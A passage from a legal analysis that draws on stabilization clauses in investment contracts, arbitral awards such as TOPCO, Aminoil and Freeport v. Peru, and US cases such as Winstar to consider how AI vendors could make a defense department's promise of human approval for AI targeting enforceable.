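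Stabilization clauses are unusual in American practice. Cameron's 2006 study lists the United States among the oil producers that do not offer them. *Stabilization in investment contracts*, from the Canadian research institute IISD, describes them as "rarely used and largely unconstitutional in most developed countries". The constitutional objection has less force against an AI use restriction, because the clauses IISD describes keep new laws from applying to a company, while a department that promises to limit how it uses one product does not exempt anyone from the law.

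### What investors and states have signed

Most investment contracts are confidential, so it is hard to know how common each type of clause is. Shemberg collected 76 contracts from the 1990s and 2000s, along with 12 model contracts that governments use as a starting point for negotiation. International law firms supplied most of them, as extracts that did not identify the project. The sample was not random, and Shemberg alone classified the clauses. The table compares all the signed contracts with the eight from developed countries, which the study labels OECD countries.

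| Type of clause | All 76 contracts | The 8 OECD contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Full freezing | 6 | 0 |
| Limited freezing | 6 | 0 |
| Full economic equilibrium | 27 | 2 |
| Limited economic equilibrium | 28 | 6 |
| Hybrid | 6 | 0 |
| None | 3 | 0 |

The absence of freezing clauses from the OECD contracts is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of those contracts concerned oil, gas or mining. Half of the 18 contracts in those industries had a freezing clause, compared with 3 of the 58 contracts in other industries. So eight contracts for roads, railways and similar projects would probably have had no freezing clause whichever countries they came from.

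The contrast among equilibrium clauses is more informative because it appears in industries that both groups of countries share. The limited clauses in OECD contracts mostly compensate the investor for laws that discriminate against it. Under Britain's model contract, the contractor is expected to comply with every new law, absorb the cost of foreseeable ones and keep the other costs down. Outside the OECD, only 2 of the 22 limited clauses confined protection to discriminatory or arbitrary measures. The other 20 would make the state pay for at least some ordinary legislation, such as a higher minimum wage. Human rights groups object to this, and Shemberg cites the legal researcher Lorenzo Cotula on the worry that it does most harm in developing countries, which need to write new laws quickly.

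*Efficient Contracting between Foreign Investors and Host States*, a law journal article, reuses Shemberg's data to argue that investors and states use their contracts to deal efficiently with the risk of legal change. The argument is subject to the limits of Shemberg's sample, but the details of the clauses give it some support. Nearly 37% of the contracts and models with equilibrium clauses required the investor to limit the cost of a new law, and over a quarter of the contracts also gave the state a share when a change in law produced a gain. No freezing or hybrid clause included either term.

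Drafters had begun to move from freezing to rebalancing well before Shemberg's study. Wälde and Ndi (1996), in *Stabilising International Investment Commitments*, observed that newer clauses no longer tried to limit the state's power to legislate, but made the state enterprise bear the financial effect of the state's decisions. Most of the practitioners Shemberg interviewed thought freezing clauses were outdated, and many lawyers said they had stopped using them because many countries' laws don't let a government promise not to legislate. The study's count partly supports them, with 55 equilibrium clauses and 12 freezing clauses. But most of those 12 dated from the previous ten years, and one, for a metals smelter, ran for 50 years with an option for 50 more.

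Cameron's 2020 article, which draws on the many contracts that have since become public, describes the change better. Investors often combined types of clause rather than simply replacing one with another. A 1989 contract between Sonatrach and the American company Anadarko has a freezing clause, a renegotiation clause and a clause that shifts new taxes to the state side, so that if one fails another may work. Cameron finds that states now more often favour rebalancing, but that several still offer freezing clauses, which he considers unreliable on their own.

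*Fiscal Stabilization in Oil and Gas Contracts* (Mansour and Nakhle, 2016) reports that developing countries remain the main users of stabilization clauses. It cites a World Bank finding that more than 30 countries revised their petroleum contracts or entire tax regimes for the industry between 1999 and 2010. Not all of those countries had promised stability, so the figure is better evidence of the risk investors face than of how well the clauses work.

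### Applying the types to human approval

An AI vendor would usually have to rewrite one of these clauses before using it, because they protect the company from new law, and the vendor needs a clause that limits what the customer does. Suppose the contract said that new law "shall not apply to the Company", and the Pentagon then removed the human-judgment standard from Directive 3000.09. The clause would have no effect, because the revised directive would govern the department's officers, not the vendor.

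Rewritten in this way, a freezing clause could commit the department to use the system under the January 2023 directive, whatever version it later adopts. The department could apply the new version to every other weapon it owns, as in Cameron's milder type of clause. The vendor would still have only the vague standard in the 2023 text to rely on. The clause should also leave room for improvements to the directive. An AI contract could apply whichever version is stricter, much as the African mining agreement let the company choose later law when it preferred it.

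Another useful example is Tunisia's 1989 model contract, under which any conflicting "new regulations, modifications or interpretation" did not apply. A vendor needs the clause to cover interpretation because a department can loosen a rule by reinterpreting it. The short commitment also favours the vendor, since a government gives up far less by fixing a rule for two years, the length of a contract like Anthropic's, than for fifty.

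An intangibility clause helps only if the contract itself contains the requirement. If the department has promised not to engage a target "unless a person has approved that engagement", the clause means it needs the vendor's consent to change those words. The clause would add almost nothing to OpenAI's human-control sentence, because that sentence depends on policy outside the contract.

A hybrid clause would first call for the department to exempt the vendor's system from the new policy by keeping the approval step for that system. The department can easily do this when the new policy only permits autonomous use. If Congress has forbidden the department to honour such restrictions, it cannot grant the exemption, and the vendor must rely on the clause's other remedies.

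A statutory version would need an act of Congress, which could authorize the Secretary to promise human approval for a fixed period and provide that later directives do not override the promise. The act would protect the vendor against the department and, if it were clear enough, against presidential orders too. It would not protect the vendor against a later Congress, because the US Constitution has no equivalent of Peru's rule on contract-laws.

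Rebalancing clauses are the most popular type among investors, but they are the worst fit for AI use restrictions. Suppose a department pays a vendor $20 million a year and then drops its approval rule. The vendor still receives $20 million, so it has suffered no economic harm that would trigger the clause, and no payment is needed to restore the balance. If the vendor charges by use and officers now use the model more, the vendor's revenue rises, and under a two-way clause it might owe the department part of the gain.

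The vendor could reply that it will lose staff or other customers once the model fires without approval. Such losses are possible but hard to prove, and they would result from the department's use of the model rather than from the change in policy. Rebalancing is better suited to changes that impose costs on the vendor directly. If Congress required that operators be able to shut down any system, as the Senate committee's draft would, the vendor might have to re-engineer its product, and an equilibrium clause could make the department share the cost.

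### A trigger that does not depend on financial loss

An AI vendor can still use the procedure of an equilibrium clause, in which a defined event triggers notice, then negotiation with a deadline, and then a fallback. The drafter has to replace the financial trigger with a change in what the rules permit. For a requirement of human approval, the trigger could be any amendment, waiver, approval or new interpretation that would allow the system to engage a target without a person's approval.

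The West African Gas Pipeline agreement of 2003 shows that states will accept a trigger defined by legal events. Benin, Ghana, Nigeria and Togo agreed on common rules for the pipeline and listed what would count as a "Regime Failure", including new laws, court rulings and conflicting international agreements. But the company's remedies depended on a material adverse effect on its position. An AI vendor would have to leave that condition out, or the clause would fail for the same reason as ordinary rebalancing.

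The contract should require the department to notify the vendor, which might otherwise never learn about a classified waiver. It should also keep the old approval rule in place during the negotiations. Without this standstill, a unit could start using the model under the looser rule on the first day, and the department would have no reason to reach an agreement.

The two sides may disagree about whether a change has loosened the rule. In Shemberg's study, 28% of the equilibrium contracts and models that had an agreed procedure let an independent expert or regulator verify the investor's costs. An expert with a security clearance could do a similar job for an AI contract, such as deciding whether a new definition of "specific target group" lets drones attack tanks that no operator selected.

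The clause also needs to specify what happens if negotiation fails. Cameron's 2006 study criticizes a Kazakh contract that gave the parties 60 days to agree on changes but left unclear what remedies the company had after that. An AI vendor could ask for the right to suspend the affected use while the rest of the service continues, and to withdraw the model if the dispute goes on. Suspension is easiest when the model runs on the vendor's own cloud. If the department holds a copy on its own network, the vendor depends on the department to switch it off.

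Defense officials will probably resist both rights, citing Trump's June memorandum, which objects to companies that can disable military systems. The vendor could meet part of this concern by agreeing not to interrupt an operation in progress and by giving the department enough time to switch suppliers. But the new supplier might accept the looser rule, and the department would then continue attacking targets without human approval, using a different model.

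## What arbitral tribunals decided when states changed the law

When a state and an investor disagree about how a new law affects their contract, they usually go to arbitration. One or three arbitrators hear the dispute and issue a binding decision, called an award. Many modern cases go through the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which is part of the World Bank.

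In the leading awards, arbitrators have generally accepted that a promise of stability binds the state that makes it. They have disagreed more about what each clause covers, and have often read the clauses narrowly. Companies that won have almost always received money, while the new law stayed in force. Each of these tendencies has at least one exception.

A company without a stabilization clause starts from a weak position when a state changes its laws. Parkerings, a Norwegian company, had a contract to run public parking in Vilnius when Lithuania changed its laws on parking and on what cities could agree to. In Parkerings v. Lithuania (2007), the tribunal rejected all the company's claims. It held that a state may pass, amend or repeal laws as it sees fit unless it has agreed otherwise, in a stabilization clause or in some other way. It added that anyone investing in Lithuania in the late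 1990s, as the country prepared to join the European Union, should have expected new laws. By that reasoning, an AI vendor that knows about the annual reviews of Directive 3000.09 would struggle to argue that it could not have expected a revision.

### The Libyan oil cases

Libya granted its oil concessions on a model contract attached to its 1955 petroleum law. *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. The Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977), an award usually known as TOPCO, quotes the contract's stabilization clause (clause 16) as Libya reworded it in 1961. Under this clause, the company's contractual rights "may not be infringed except by agreement of both parties", and later changes to the petroleum regulations would not affect those rights without the company's consent.

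After Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969, Libya nationalized the concessions. It took BP's in 1971. In 1973 it took 51% of the concessions of several other companies, including Texaco, its partner California Asiatic, and the Libyan American Oil Company (LIAMCO), and in 1974 it took the remaining 49%. BP and LIAMCO each went to arbitration, as did Texaco and California Asiatic jointly. Libya refused to take part, so a single arbitrator decided each case without hearing a defence.

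Gunnar Lagergren of Sweden decided BP's case first, in 1973. Quimbee's *BP Exploration Co. (Libya) Ltd. v. Government of the Libyan Arab Public*, a summary for law students, describes a 50-year concession whose terms could change only by mutual consent. Lagergren held that Libya had broken it to punish Britain for its policy in the Persian Gulf, but that BP was entitled only to damages, not to the return of its concession. He later declined BP's request to reopen the award, according to ICCA's *British Petroleum Company (Libya) Ltd v Government of the Libyan Arab Republic*, an entry in an arbitration council's database.

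René-Jean Dupuy, a French law professor, went further in TOPCO. He accepted that every state has the right to nationalize property, but reasoned that a state exercises its sovereignty when it makes a binding promise and cannot later cite that sovereignty as a reason to break it. Clause 16 left Libya free to change its petroleum law for everyone else, and only made those changes ineffective against these companies for a limited time. The same reasoning is a fair answer to a defense department that calls a use restriction a surrender of its command authority.

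Dupuy then ordered Libya to perform the contracts. According to ICCA's *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. Government of the Libyan Arab Republic*, he based the order on a finding that full restitution was not impossible. No tribunal had before ordered a state to carry out an economic development contract with a foreign company.

Three months later Sobhi Mahmassani, the arbitrator in LIAMCO's case, disagreed with Dupuy about the breach and the remedy. According to *Libyan American Oil Company (LIAMCO) v The Libyan Arab Republic*, a case summary from BIICL, a London legal institute, he held that a state may lawfully nationalize a concession if it does not discriminate or otherwise act wrongfully, but must compensate the company for ending the contract early. He refused to order restitution because forcing a state to return property would be "an intolerable interference in the internal sovereignty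 of States".

The contracts were too alike to explain these differences. The arbitrators disagreed about the law, and a company signing a Libyan concession in the 1950s could not have known which view its arbitrator would take. The disagreement over restitution had little practical effect. Eight months after Dupuy's award, Libya agreed to supply the two companies with $152 million of crude oil over 15 months, and they agreed to end the proceedings. His order may have helped them get a better settlement, but they did not get their concessions back.

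Dupuy also sat on the tribunal in AGIP v. Congo (1979), which involved a more specific promise. In 1974 Congo nationalized fuel distribution but exempted the local subsidiary of AGIP, an Italian oil company, in return for half its shares. Congo also promised not to apply later laws that would change the subsidiary's status as a private company. The next year, Congo nationalized the subsidiary. The tribunal held that Congo could still legislate freely for anyone to whom it had made no such promise, but could not rely on the new law against AGIP, and it awarded damages.

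### Aminoil and general wording

In 1948 the ruler of Kuwait granted the American Independent Oil Company (Aminoil) a 60-year concession. Article 17, which the tribunal quotes in *Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil Company (AMINOIL)* (1982), barred the ruler from annulling the agreement "by general or special legislation", by administrative measures "or by any other act whatever", except in a few listed cases. In 1977, after talks about Aminoil's share of the profits from high oil prices failed, Kuwait ended the concession by decree, took over the company's assets and set up a committee to assess fair compensation.

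Kuwait, unlike Libya, defended itself in the case that *Aminoil Revisited* describes (Hunter and Sinclair, 2005). Hunter was one of Kuwait's lawyers. Kuwait argued that the stabilization clauses dated from the years of British protection and should not bind an independent state. The tribunal disagreed because Kuwait had confirmed them after independence. It also rejected an argument that the clauses only repeated the ordinary rule that parties must keep their contracts. The arbitrators held that an interpreter should give every clause some useful meaning, and that the purpose of these clauses was to protect the company from a contracting party that could also use public power.

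Yet two of the three arbitrators, Paul Reuter and Hamed Sultan, found that the nationalization did not breach Article 17. They accepted that a state can promise not to nationalize, but thought the commitment so serious that the state would have to make it expressly in the contract, and only for a limited time. Article 17 did not mention nationalization, and the concession was to last an "especially long" 60 years. They therefore read the clause as forbidding only confiscation, and did not regard a takeover as confiscation if the state provided for fair compensation.

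The majority also relied on the parties' conduct. During the 1970s, as the oil states gained bargaining power, Aminoil had accepted higher taxes and royalties and had let Kuwait set prices. Some of these demands came with a warning that companies that refused should stop producing. Aminoil complained of duress, but the tribunal was not satisfied that Kuwait had forced it to agree. In the majority's view, time and the parties' "acquiescence or conduct" had changed the nature of the contract, so that the state could end it if it paid compensation.

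In a separate opinion, Gerald Fitzmaurice, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, agreed with the sums the tribunal awarded but not with its reading of the clauses. He thought they covered any measure that ended the concession early, and he called it an "illusion" to think that paying money made a forced takeover any less confiscatory. His reading is closer to the text, since "any other act whatever" plainly includes a nationalization decree. Hunter and Sinclair report that the jurist Francis Mann called the majority's reading a "blatant distortion of plain language". The majority had a better point about the length of the commitment, because it is reasonable to hesitate before deciding that a ruler under foreign protection had bound every government until 2008.

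A clause that protects a use restriction against "any change in law" could fail as Article 17 did, because a tribunal may not read general words as preventing an act it regards as central to government. Listing the changes the clause covers, such as an amendment to Directive 3000.09, a waiver, or a presidential order, would be safer. A two-year contract would at least avoid the objection to Aminoil's 60-year term. The vendor should also object promptly whenever the customer goes beyond the restriction, even in small ways, and the contract should state that silence is not consent.

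### Ecuador's windfall levy

Burlington and Perenco were partners in two Ecuadorian oil fields. Their production contracts had a kind of equilibrium clause. If a tax change affected the contract's economics, a correction factor would adjust each side's share of the oil to offset the effect. In 2006 Ecuador began taking half of the companies' revenue above a reference price, and in 2007 it raised the rate to 99%.

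In Burlington v. Ecuador (2012), the tribunal read the clause as mandatory, so Ecuador could impose the levy but had to apply the correction. But the tribunal held that Burlington could not use the investment treaty to enforce promises made to its subsidiary, which had signed the contracts. It also found that the levy had not destroyed enough of the investment's value to count as an expropriation. Burlington recovered damages only because Ecuador later seized the oil fields.

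The tribunal in Perenco v. Ecuador (2014) found that the 50% levy was compatible with Ecuador's treaty duty to treat investors fairly, but that the 99% levy was not. Perenco therefore won in part because the increase to 99% was so extreme, and a company drafting a clause cannot count on a future change in law being that extreme.

Burlington's difficulty could easily arise in AI procurement, where a developer may supply a government through a cloud provider or another contractor. If the department makes its promise only to that intermediary, the developer may have no right to enforce it. The developer should either sign the restriction or be named in the contract as entitled to enforce it.

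### Peru's stability agreements

Peru's legal stability agreements have led to some of the most closely argued disputes over what a state's promise of stability covers. In one case, a Bermudan subsidiary of Duke Energy, an American power company, had an agreement that guaranteed a stable tax regime. Peru's tax authority later claimed $48.3 million in unpaid tax, interest and penalties for 1996 to 1999. Peru had not changed the tax code. The tax authority argued that the owners of a Peruvian power company had carried out sham transactions to exploit a tax benefit for mergers, and that the Peruvian company had used the wrong depreciation rates.

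In *Duke Energy International Peru Investments No. 1 Ltd. v. Republic of Peru*, Whitsitt (2008) explains that the tribunal took tax stability to mean three things. Peru could not amend the tax rules to the investor's detriment. If it had a settled interpretation of a rule when it signed, it could not change that interpretation to the investor's detriment. Even without a settled interpretation, it could not apply a rule in a patently unreasonable or arbitrary way. But the investor was not entitled to whichever interpretation suited it best. A majority of the tribunal rejected Duke's claim about depreciation, but Duke won its claim about the merger transactions.

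An AI vendor would most want to copy the protection for settled interpretations. Under a contract that fixed the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, the department's lawyers might later interpret an operator's approval of a tank formation as covering each tank after the formation had scattered. The vendor could object only if the department had settled on a different interpretation before signing. That would be hard to prove, because American officials have long defended the flexibility of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The vendor could instead attach the agreed interpretation to the contract.

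Four months after the Duke award, another tribunal took a narrower view of a Peruvian stability agreement. According to IISD, Duke also controlled the investor in this case, Aguaytia Energy. *Peru wins dispute with American energy firm* (Cabrera Diaz, 2008) reports that the tribunal held that the agreement did not give Aguaytia the substantive rights it claimed. Peru had promised to keep the rules that protected investors from discrimination stable. In the tribunal's view, this "in no way implies a substantive right protecting against future discrimination" (quoted on the website Globalized Americas).

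A state that promises to keep a rule in force has not necessarily promised to obey it. This distinction matters for a clause about department policy. If the Pentagon promised a vendor only that the human-judgment standard would "remain in force", a unit could ignore the standard without putting the Pentagon in breach. The vendor also needs a promise that the department will comply with the standard.

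### Freeport and the second plant

Freeport-McMoRan, an American mining company, owns most of the company that operates Peru's Cerro Verde copper mine. In 1998 the operator signed a stability agreement with Peru in connection with a $237 million expansion of its leaching plant, which dissolves copper out of heaps of ore. In 2004 Peru adopted a mining royalty, and the operator committed $850 million to a concentrator, a new plant at the mine that used a different ore and process to make a different product. The tax authority charged the royalty on ore processed in the concentrator, and Freeport claimed that the 1998 agreement exempted that ore.

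In ICSID's *Freeport-McMoran Inc. v. Republic of Peru* (2024), Freeport argued that the agreement protected the whole mining concession. Its evidence included a clause that tied the leaching project to the concessions listed in an annex and let the company add other mining rights to the project. Two witnesses who said they had helped draft the mining law also testified that stability covered every investment within a concession. The tribunal rejected the argument, mainly because the agreement repeatedly referred to "the leaching project" and never mentioned a concentrator. One of Freeport's own witnesses had called the reference to leaching "the elephant in the room". The tribunal read the clause about concessions as a description of where the project was.

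The tribunal's reading of the contract is persuasive, but its reading of the mining law is less so. Under Article 83, the benefit applied "exclusively" to the activities of the company that received the investment. The tribunal thought that "exclusively" made sense only if the benefit was limited to the project in the investment plan. But the sentence does not mention a project, so the word could equally have been meant to exclude other companies in the same group. Peru had a stronger statutory argument in a neighbouring regulation, which limited the guarantees to the investments a company made within its concessions.

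Freeport also relied on what officials had said. Its witnesses testified that María Chappuis, a senior official at the mining ministry, had assured the company that the concentrator would be covered if it expanded one of its permits. Nobody had kept a written record. Chappuis testified that when the company asked whether it should put its request in writing, she replied, "I think not." The tribunal doubted that she had given the assurance, and held that in any case she had no authority to change an agreement that more senior officials had approved. The ministry had written in 2003 that the stable regime applied to the leaching project "and not to the company". In August 2004 the company told the ministry that it needed certainty before it could invest more than $800 million.

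The company also lost on taxes charged to the leaching plant, even though the agreement covered the plant. Some of the tax authority's assessments applied the ordinary rules to the whole mine. The tribunal held that the company had to keep separate accounts for its protected and unprotected activities. The company had not done so, and it had not given the tax authority documents showing which assets belonged to the leaching project.

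AI products change faster than copper mines, so AI contracts are more exposed to this kind of reading. Suppose a contract forbids using "the pilot assistant" to engage targets without a person's approval. A year later, the vendor trains a new targeting model for the department under an amendment that doesn't repeat the restriction. The department could argue, as Peru did, that the promise covered only the project it named. The restriction should therefore cover every model the vendor supplies, including successors and versions adapted for the customer. The vendor will also need records of how the department uses each model, which may be hard to get from a classified network.

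Freeport's evidence about Chappuis resembles some of what OpenAI has offered about its own contract. Katrina Mulligan's statement about "applicable law" described only OpenAI's intention, much as the belief that Peru had agreed was only the mining company's. If the department's reported assurance about the NSA is only oral, or came from an official without authority to amend the contract, the Freeport award suggests it may carry little legal weight.

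The Freeport case is not over. In September 2024 Freeport-McMoRan filed its *Application for Partial Annulment*, which asked an ICSID committee to annul part of the award because of alleged errors by the tribunal's majority. Such a committee can set an award aside only on limited grounds and does not rehear the case. In ICSID's *Decision on the Respondent's Request for Suspension of the Proceeding* (2026), dated 10 April, the committee suspended the annulment proceeding while Peru sought an interpretation of the award. Peru's request concerns penalties and interest on the royalties, not the meaning of "the leaching project". Freeport-McMoRan's *Rejoinder on the Application for Interpretation* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing over that request in July.

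### What the companies recovered

Even companies that proved their case usually received much less than they asked for. The table gives the sums in five of the disputes. The claims are not strictly comparable, because Duke's figure is the tax bill it was disputing.

| Case | Amount in dispute | Award |
|---|---|---|
| LIAMCO v. Libya | $207.7 million | $79.9 million, plus interest and costs |
| Aminoil v. Kuwait | $2,587 million for the loss of the concession | $206 million, or $83 million after Aminoil's debts to Kuwait; $179 million with interest and inflation |
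| Duke Energy v. Peru | $48.3 million tax bill | $18.4 million, plus interest |
| Aguaytia v. Peru | $142 million | Nothing |
| Freeport v. Peru | More than $1 billion | Nothing |

The Freeport figure comes from Baker Botts (2024), the law firm that represented Peru and so had good reason to emphasise how much its client had saved.

In the LIAMCO case, the arbitrator, Mahmassani, gave the company everything it claimed for its physical assets, about $13.9 million. LIAMCO also claimed $186 million for the profits it would have made from its main oil field until 1988. An alternative estimate, based on what Libya's state oil company was earning from the same share of the field, was far lower because Libya had since raised taxes and royalties. Mahmassani called both estimates exaggerated and awarded $66 million as "equitable compensation". The BIICL summary gives no formula for this figure.

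Two smaller parts of LIAMCO's case are closer to the position of an AI vendor. The company claimed $7.5 million for a second field that it had never developed but that high oil prices might have made profitable. Mahmassani refused because the loss was not certain and direct. He might well refuse a vendor's claim for the same reason if it expected to lose staff or customers after its model fired a weapon without human approval. LIAMCO also had a concession where nobody had found oil, and it asked for a declaration of its rights there but no compensation. A vendor that has lost no money might likewise get only a declaration that the department broke its promise. This could still be worth having if the vendor mainly wants public accountability, but a classified contract may prevent it from publishing the decision.

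A stabilization clause can increase the compensation a state owes even when it does not make the state's act unlawful. The Aminoil tribunal considered the clauses, along with the history of the concession, when it decided what compensation was appropriate. It also allowed for the "reasonable rate of return" that the parties had written into their 1973 draft agreement, and put this at $10 million a year. The parties had agreed beforehand that Kuwait would not have to hand back the oil fields, so the tribunal did not have to choose between restitution and compensation. Hunter and Sinclair say that Kuwait promptly sent a cheque for $179 million.

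The clause was useful to Aminoil, which wanted a return on its investment and got a respectable one. But Kuwait paid $179 million for assets that, on Hunter and Sinclair's account, were worth many times as much. If a department can break an AI vendor's use restriction and pay a modest sum afterwards, it may treat the payment as a fee for doing so. Agreeing a sum for each breach in advance would raise that fee, although a tribunal or court may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment.

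### How far the awards apply to AI contracts

Published awards are a poor guide to how often stabilization clauses work. If a finance minister exempts a company from a new tax because of a clause, there is no dispute and so no award. There is also no award when a company gives in. LIAMCO said that concession holders in Libya accepted higher taxes and royalties under threat of full nationalization after the first takeovers of 1973. Many other disputes end in private settlements or confidential arbitrations. The published cases tend to involve large sums and parties that could not agree, so they can't be used to calculate the chance that a given clause will work.

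Some of the remaining awards are also weak precedents. No lawyer represented Libya in its arbitrations, which may have made it easier for Dupuy to order restitution. Hunter and Sinclair contrast this with Aminoil, where experienced lawyers contested every point, though Hunter was one of those lawyers. No tribunal has to follow another's award, and the two Peruvian decisions of 2008 show how much can depend on the exact terms of the guarantee and on which arbitrators interpret it.

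A larger difficulty is that these companies were all protecting their own property or income. Libya, Congo and Kuwait took businesses, while Ecuador and Peru charged levies, royalties or taxes. No company asked a tribunal to hold a state to a promise about how it would treat other people, such as civilians near a drone strike or Americans whose messages an agency might search. Arbitrators could be stricter with such a promise than the Aminoil majority was, because the use of force is even more central to government than oil is. Or they could be more lenient, because a state that limits its use of one product gives up much less than one that promises not to nationalize an industry. The awards do not settle which is more likely.

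Investment treaties protect foreign investors, and ICSID hears disputes between a state and nationals of another state, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not use either against the United States. They could conceivably use them against a foreign government if they could show that a software contract counts as an investment. An American vendor with a Pentagon contract has to rely on American law and judges unless it negotiates private arbitration, which few agencies would accept for a dispute about weapons.

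## Whether a government can bind itself under US law

American courts will rarely enforce an agency's promise that a new law will not apply to a company. But they may well enforce a promise to pay the company if a new law prevents the agency from honoring the contract, and companies have recovered more than $100 million this way.

A vendor whose contract restricts AI use may need neither promise, because a department that loosens its own rules can still follow the stricter limits in the contract. But if the vendor sued, government lawyers could try three defences that no private customer has.

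### Three defences

The defences grew out of the English idea, stated by William Blackstone in 1765, that one Parliament cannot bind the next because each has the same supreme authority. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), Justice David Souter explained why Americans adopted this idea only in part. The Constitution limits every legislature, and its Contracts Clause forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts. In 1810 the Court used the clause to stop Georgia from taking back land that an earlier legislature had granted.

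Under the reserved powers doctrine, a state cannot contract away certain powers. Judges developed the rule because a careless legislature could otherwise sign away powers the state would later need. In Stone v. Mississippi (1880), the state had chartered a lottery company and soon afterwards outlawed lotteries. The company argued that its charter protected it, but the Court held that a legislature "cannot bargain away the police power of a State", meaning its general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare.

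Stone is a weaker authority on federal contracts, because the Contracts Clause restricts only the states. A company that sues the United States relies mainly on ordinary contract law, along with the Constitution's protection of property. In 1934, the Court held the government to war-risk insurance policies that Congress had tried to cancel. Government lawyers argued in Winstar that the reasoning behind reserved powers also applies to federal contracts. Souter replied that it might, but that this did not matter because the companies were seeking money and were not trying to stop Congress from legislating.

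Under the unmistakability doctrine, courts read a contract as giving up a government's sovereign power only if it does so in unmistakable terms. The Jicarilla Apache Tribe, for instance, leased land to oil companies in return for royalties and later taxed the oil. The companies argued that their leases ruled out the tax, but the leases did not mention taxes, and in 1982 the Supreme Court refused to infer from that silence that the tribe had waived its power to tax.

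This rule can apply even when a company asks only for money. If a state promises a tax exemption but collects the tax anyway, a court-ordered refund has the same effect as forbidding the tax. Souter therefore asked whether enforcing a promise would block the government from using a sovereign power. Refunding a tax would, but awarding damages for the government's failure to buy food for the army would not. He thought an enormous variety of contracts fell between these two.

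The third defence, the sovereign acts doctrine, is the one a defense department would be most likely to raise. In Horowitz v. United States (1925), the army's Ordnance Department sold silk to a buyer and promised to ship it within a set time. The federal Railroad Administration then put an embargo on silk freight, and by the time the silk arrived its price had fallen. The Court refused to award damages because an embargo would have excused a private seller, and the government as seller should not be held to a stricter standard.

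Souter divided the defence into two stages, and a vendor can defeat it at either. The government must first show that its act was "public and general", and not a way of escaping its own contracts. If it does, it may plead that the act made performance impossible, although a private party could not be excused by an obstacle it had created itself. The government must then satisfy the ordinary rules on impossibility. Both sides must have signed on the assumption that no such event would occur, and the contract must not have placed the risk on the government.

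### The savings banks in Winstar

Winstar arose from the collapse of American savings banks, known as thrifts, in the 1980s. In 1985 federal regulators estimated that closing every insolvent thrift would cost $15.8 billion, but the deposit insurance fund held only $4.55 billion. Regulators instead persuaded stronger firms and outside investors to take over the failing thrifts.

These deals made sense only with an accounting concession. One failing thrift, in Broward County, Florida, owed $734 million more than its assets were worth. Glendale, the bank that took it over, had a net worth of $277 million, so the merger would have left Glendale insolvent by about $460 million. The regulators let Glendale record the thrift's shortfall as an asset called "supervisory goodwill", count it towards its required capital, and write it off over 40 years. Winstar and Statesman, two other buyers, got similar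 terms.

In 1989 Congress passed FIRREA, a statute that stopped thrifts from counting goodwill this way after a short transition. Regulators seized and liquidated the thrifts that Winstar and Statesman had bought. Glendale survived by raising private capital. All three companies sued for damages.

The government first argued that the merger papers had only described the accounting policy at the time. Howard and Versweyveld make the same argument about the sentence in OpenAI's contract that cites Directive 3000.09. Souter rejected the government's argument because the agreements expressly made the regulators' resolutions and letters part of the bargain, and because it would have been "irrational" for Glendale to stake its existence on a policy that might change. An AI vendor could use the first reason if it listed the relevant policy as part of its agreement. It would have trouble using the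 second, because a revised Pentagon directive would not bankrupt a large AI company.

The government also relied on a clause in Winstar's agreement under which accounting rules could change as regulators "subsequently clarified, interpreted, or amended" them. This wording looks like a dynamic reference and might easily have lost the company the case, but an earlier sentence gave the resolution approving the merger priority over any conflicting regulation. Souter thought the whole clause, if anything, favoured locking in the old treatment. A vendor whose contract contains both a fixed restriction and a general duty to follow current policy needs a similar sentence saying which prevails.

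### How the justices divided

Seven of the nine justices agreed that the government owed damages, but no majority agreed on why. Souter, writing for four of them, treated the promise as a kind of insurance. He borrowed Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of a person who promises that it will rain tomorrow. That person can't make it rain, but can agree to pay if it stays dry. Likewise, the regulators could not stop Congress from changing the capital rules, but they could agree that the government would bear the loss. Since Congress remained free to legislate, Souter saw no reason to require unmistakable terms.

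Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two others, considered this distinction novel and unconvincing, because almost every contract amounts to a promise to pay if one does not perform. He applied the unmistakability doctrine, which he understood as a common-sense presumption that governments do not ordinarily agree to limit their own lawmaking. He found that the thrifts had overcome it because the regulators had promised in unmistakable terms to treat them in a particular way in the future.

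Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined most of his opinion. He would have required unmistakable terms even for a damages claim, and would have accepted FIRREA as a sovereign act because it was a general banking law.

Souter had even less support for his view that FIRREA was not "public and general"; only two colleagues joined that part of his opinion. He pointed out that members of Congress had openly debated whether the bill would break the merger agreements, and that some of the bill's supporters had called those agreements bad deals. In his view, the doctrine does not protect a statute if a substantial part of its effect is to release the government from its own contracts, even if it is worded generally.

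Justice Sandra Day O'Connor did not join that part but accepted his alternative ground. Regulators had changed the capital rules three times in 1982 alone, so the parties could not have assumed when they signed that the rules would stay the same. The agreements also put the risk of a change on the government. The government therefore could not plead impossibility, regardless of what kind of act FIRREA was.

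A careful vendor should draft the clause to satisfy Scalia's approach, because a clause clear enough to do that would also satisfy Souter's. The clause should identify the legal changes it covers and state that the government will bear the consequences of each.

### Oil leases tied to existing law

The Supreme Court case with the closest thing to a freezing clause is *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000). In 1981 Mobil and Marathon paid the government $156 million for leases off the coast of North Carolina. The leases were subject to two named statutes and to the regulations under them that existed "upon the effective date". Future regulations under those statutes would also apply, but only if they were for preventing waste and conserving resources. The leases were also subject to "all other applicable statutes and regulations".

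The companies still needed permission to explore. Under the law in force when they signed, the Interior Department had to approve a satisfactory exploration plan within 30 days. In August 1990, two days before the companies submitted theirs, a new statute took effect. It barred any approval for at least 13 months and required a further environmental review. Interior told North Carolina's governor that the plan was "approvable in all respects" but that the new law prevented approval. The delay lasted at least four years.

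The government argued that rules already covered by the leases allowed the delay. One of them let Interior suspend work to conduct "an environmental analysis", and the new statute called for one. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for eight justices, disagreed. The leases listed the future regulations that would apply, so the final item had to mean only law that already existed, a reading the government did not dispute. Without that limit, he wrote, the companies "would have spent $156 million to buy next to nothing". An old regulation could not bring in the requirements of a new statute that the leases excluded. Applying the later statute was a breach serious enough to count as repudiation, and the government had to return the money. The one dissenter, Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that the government had breached the leases but thought a full refund excessive.

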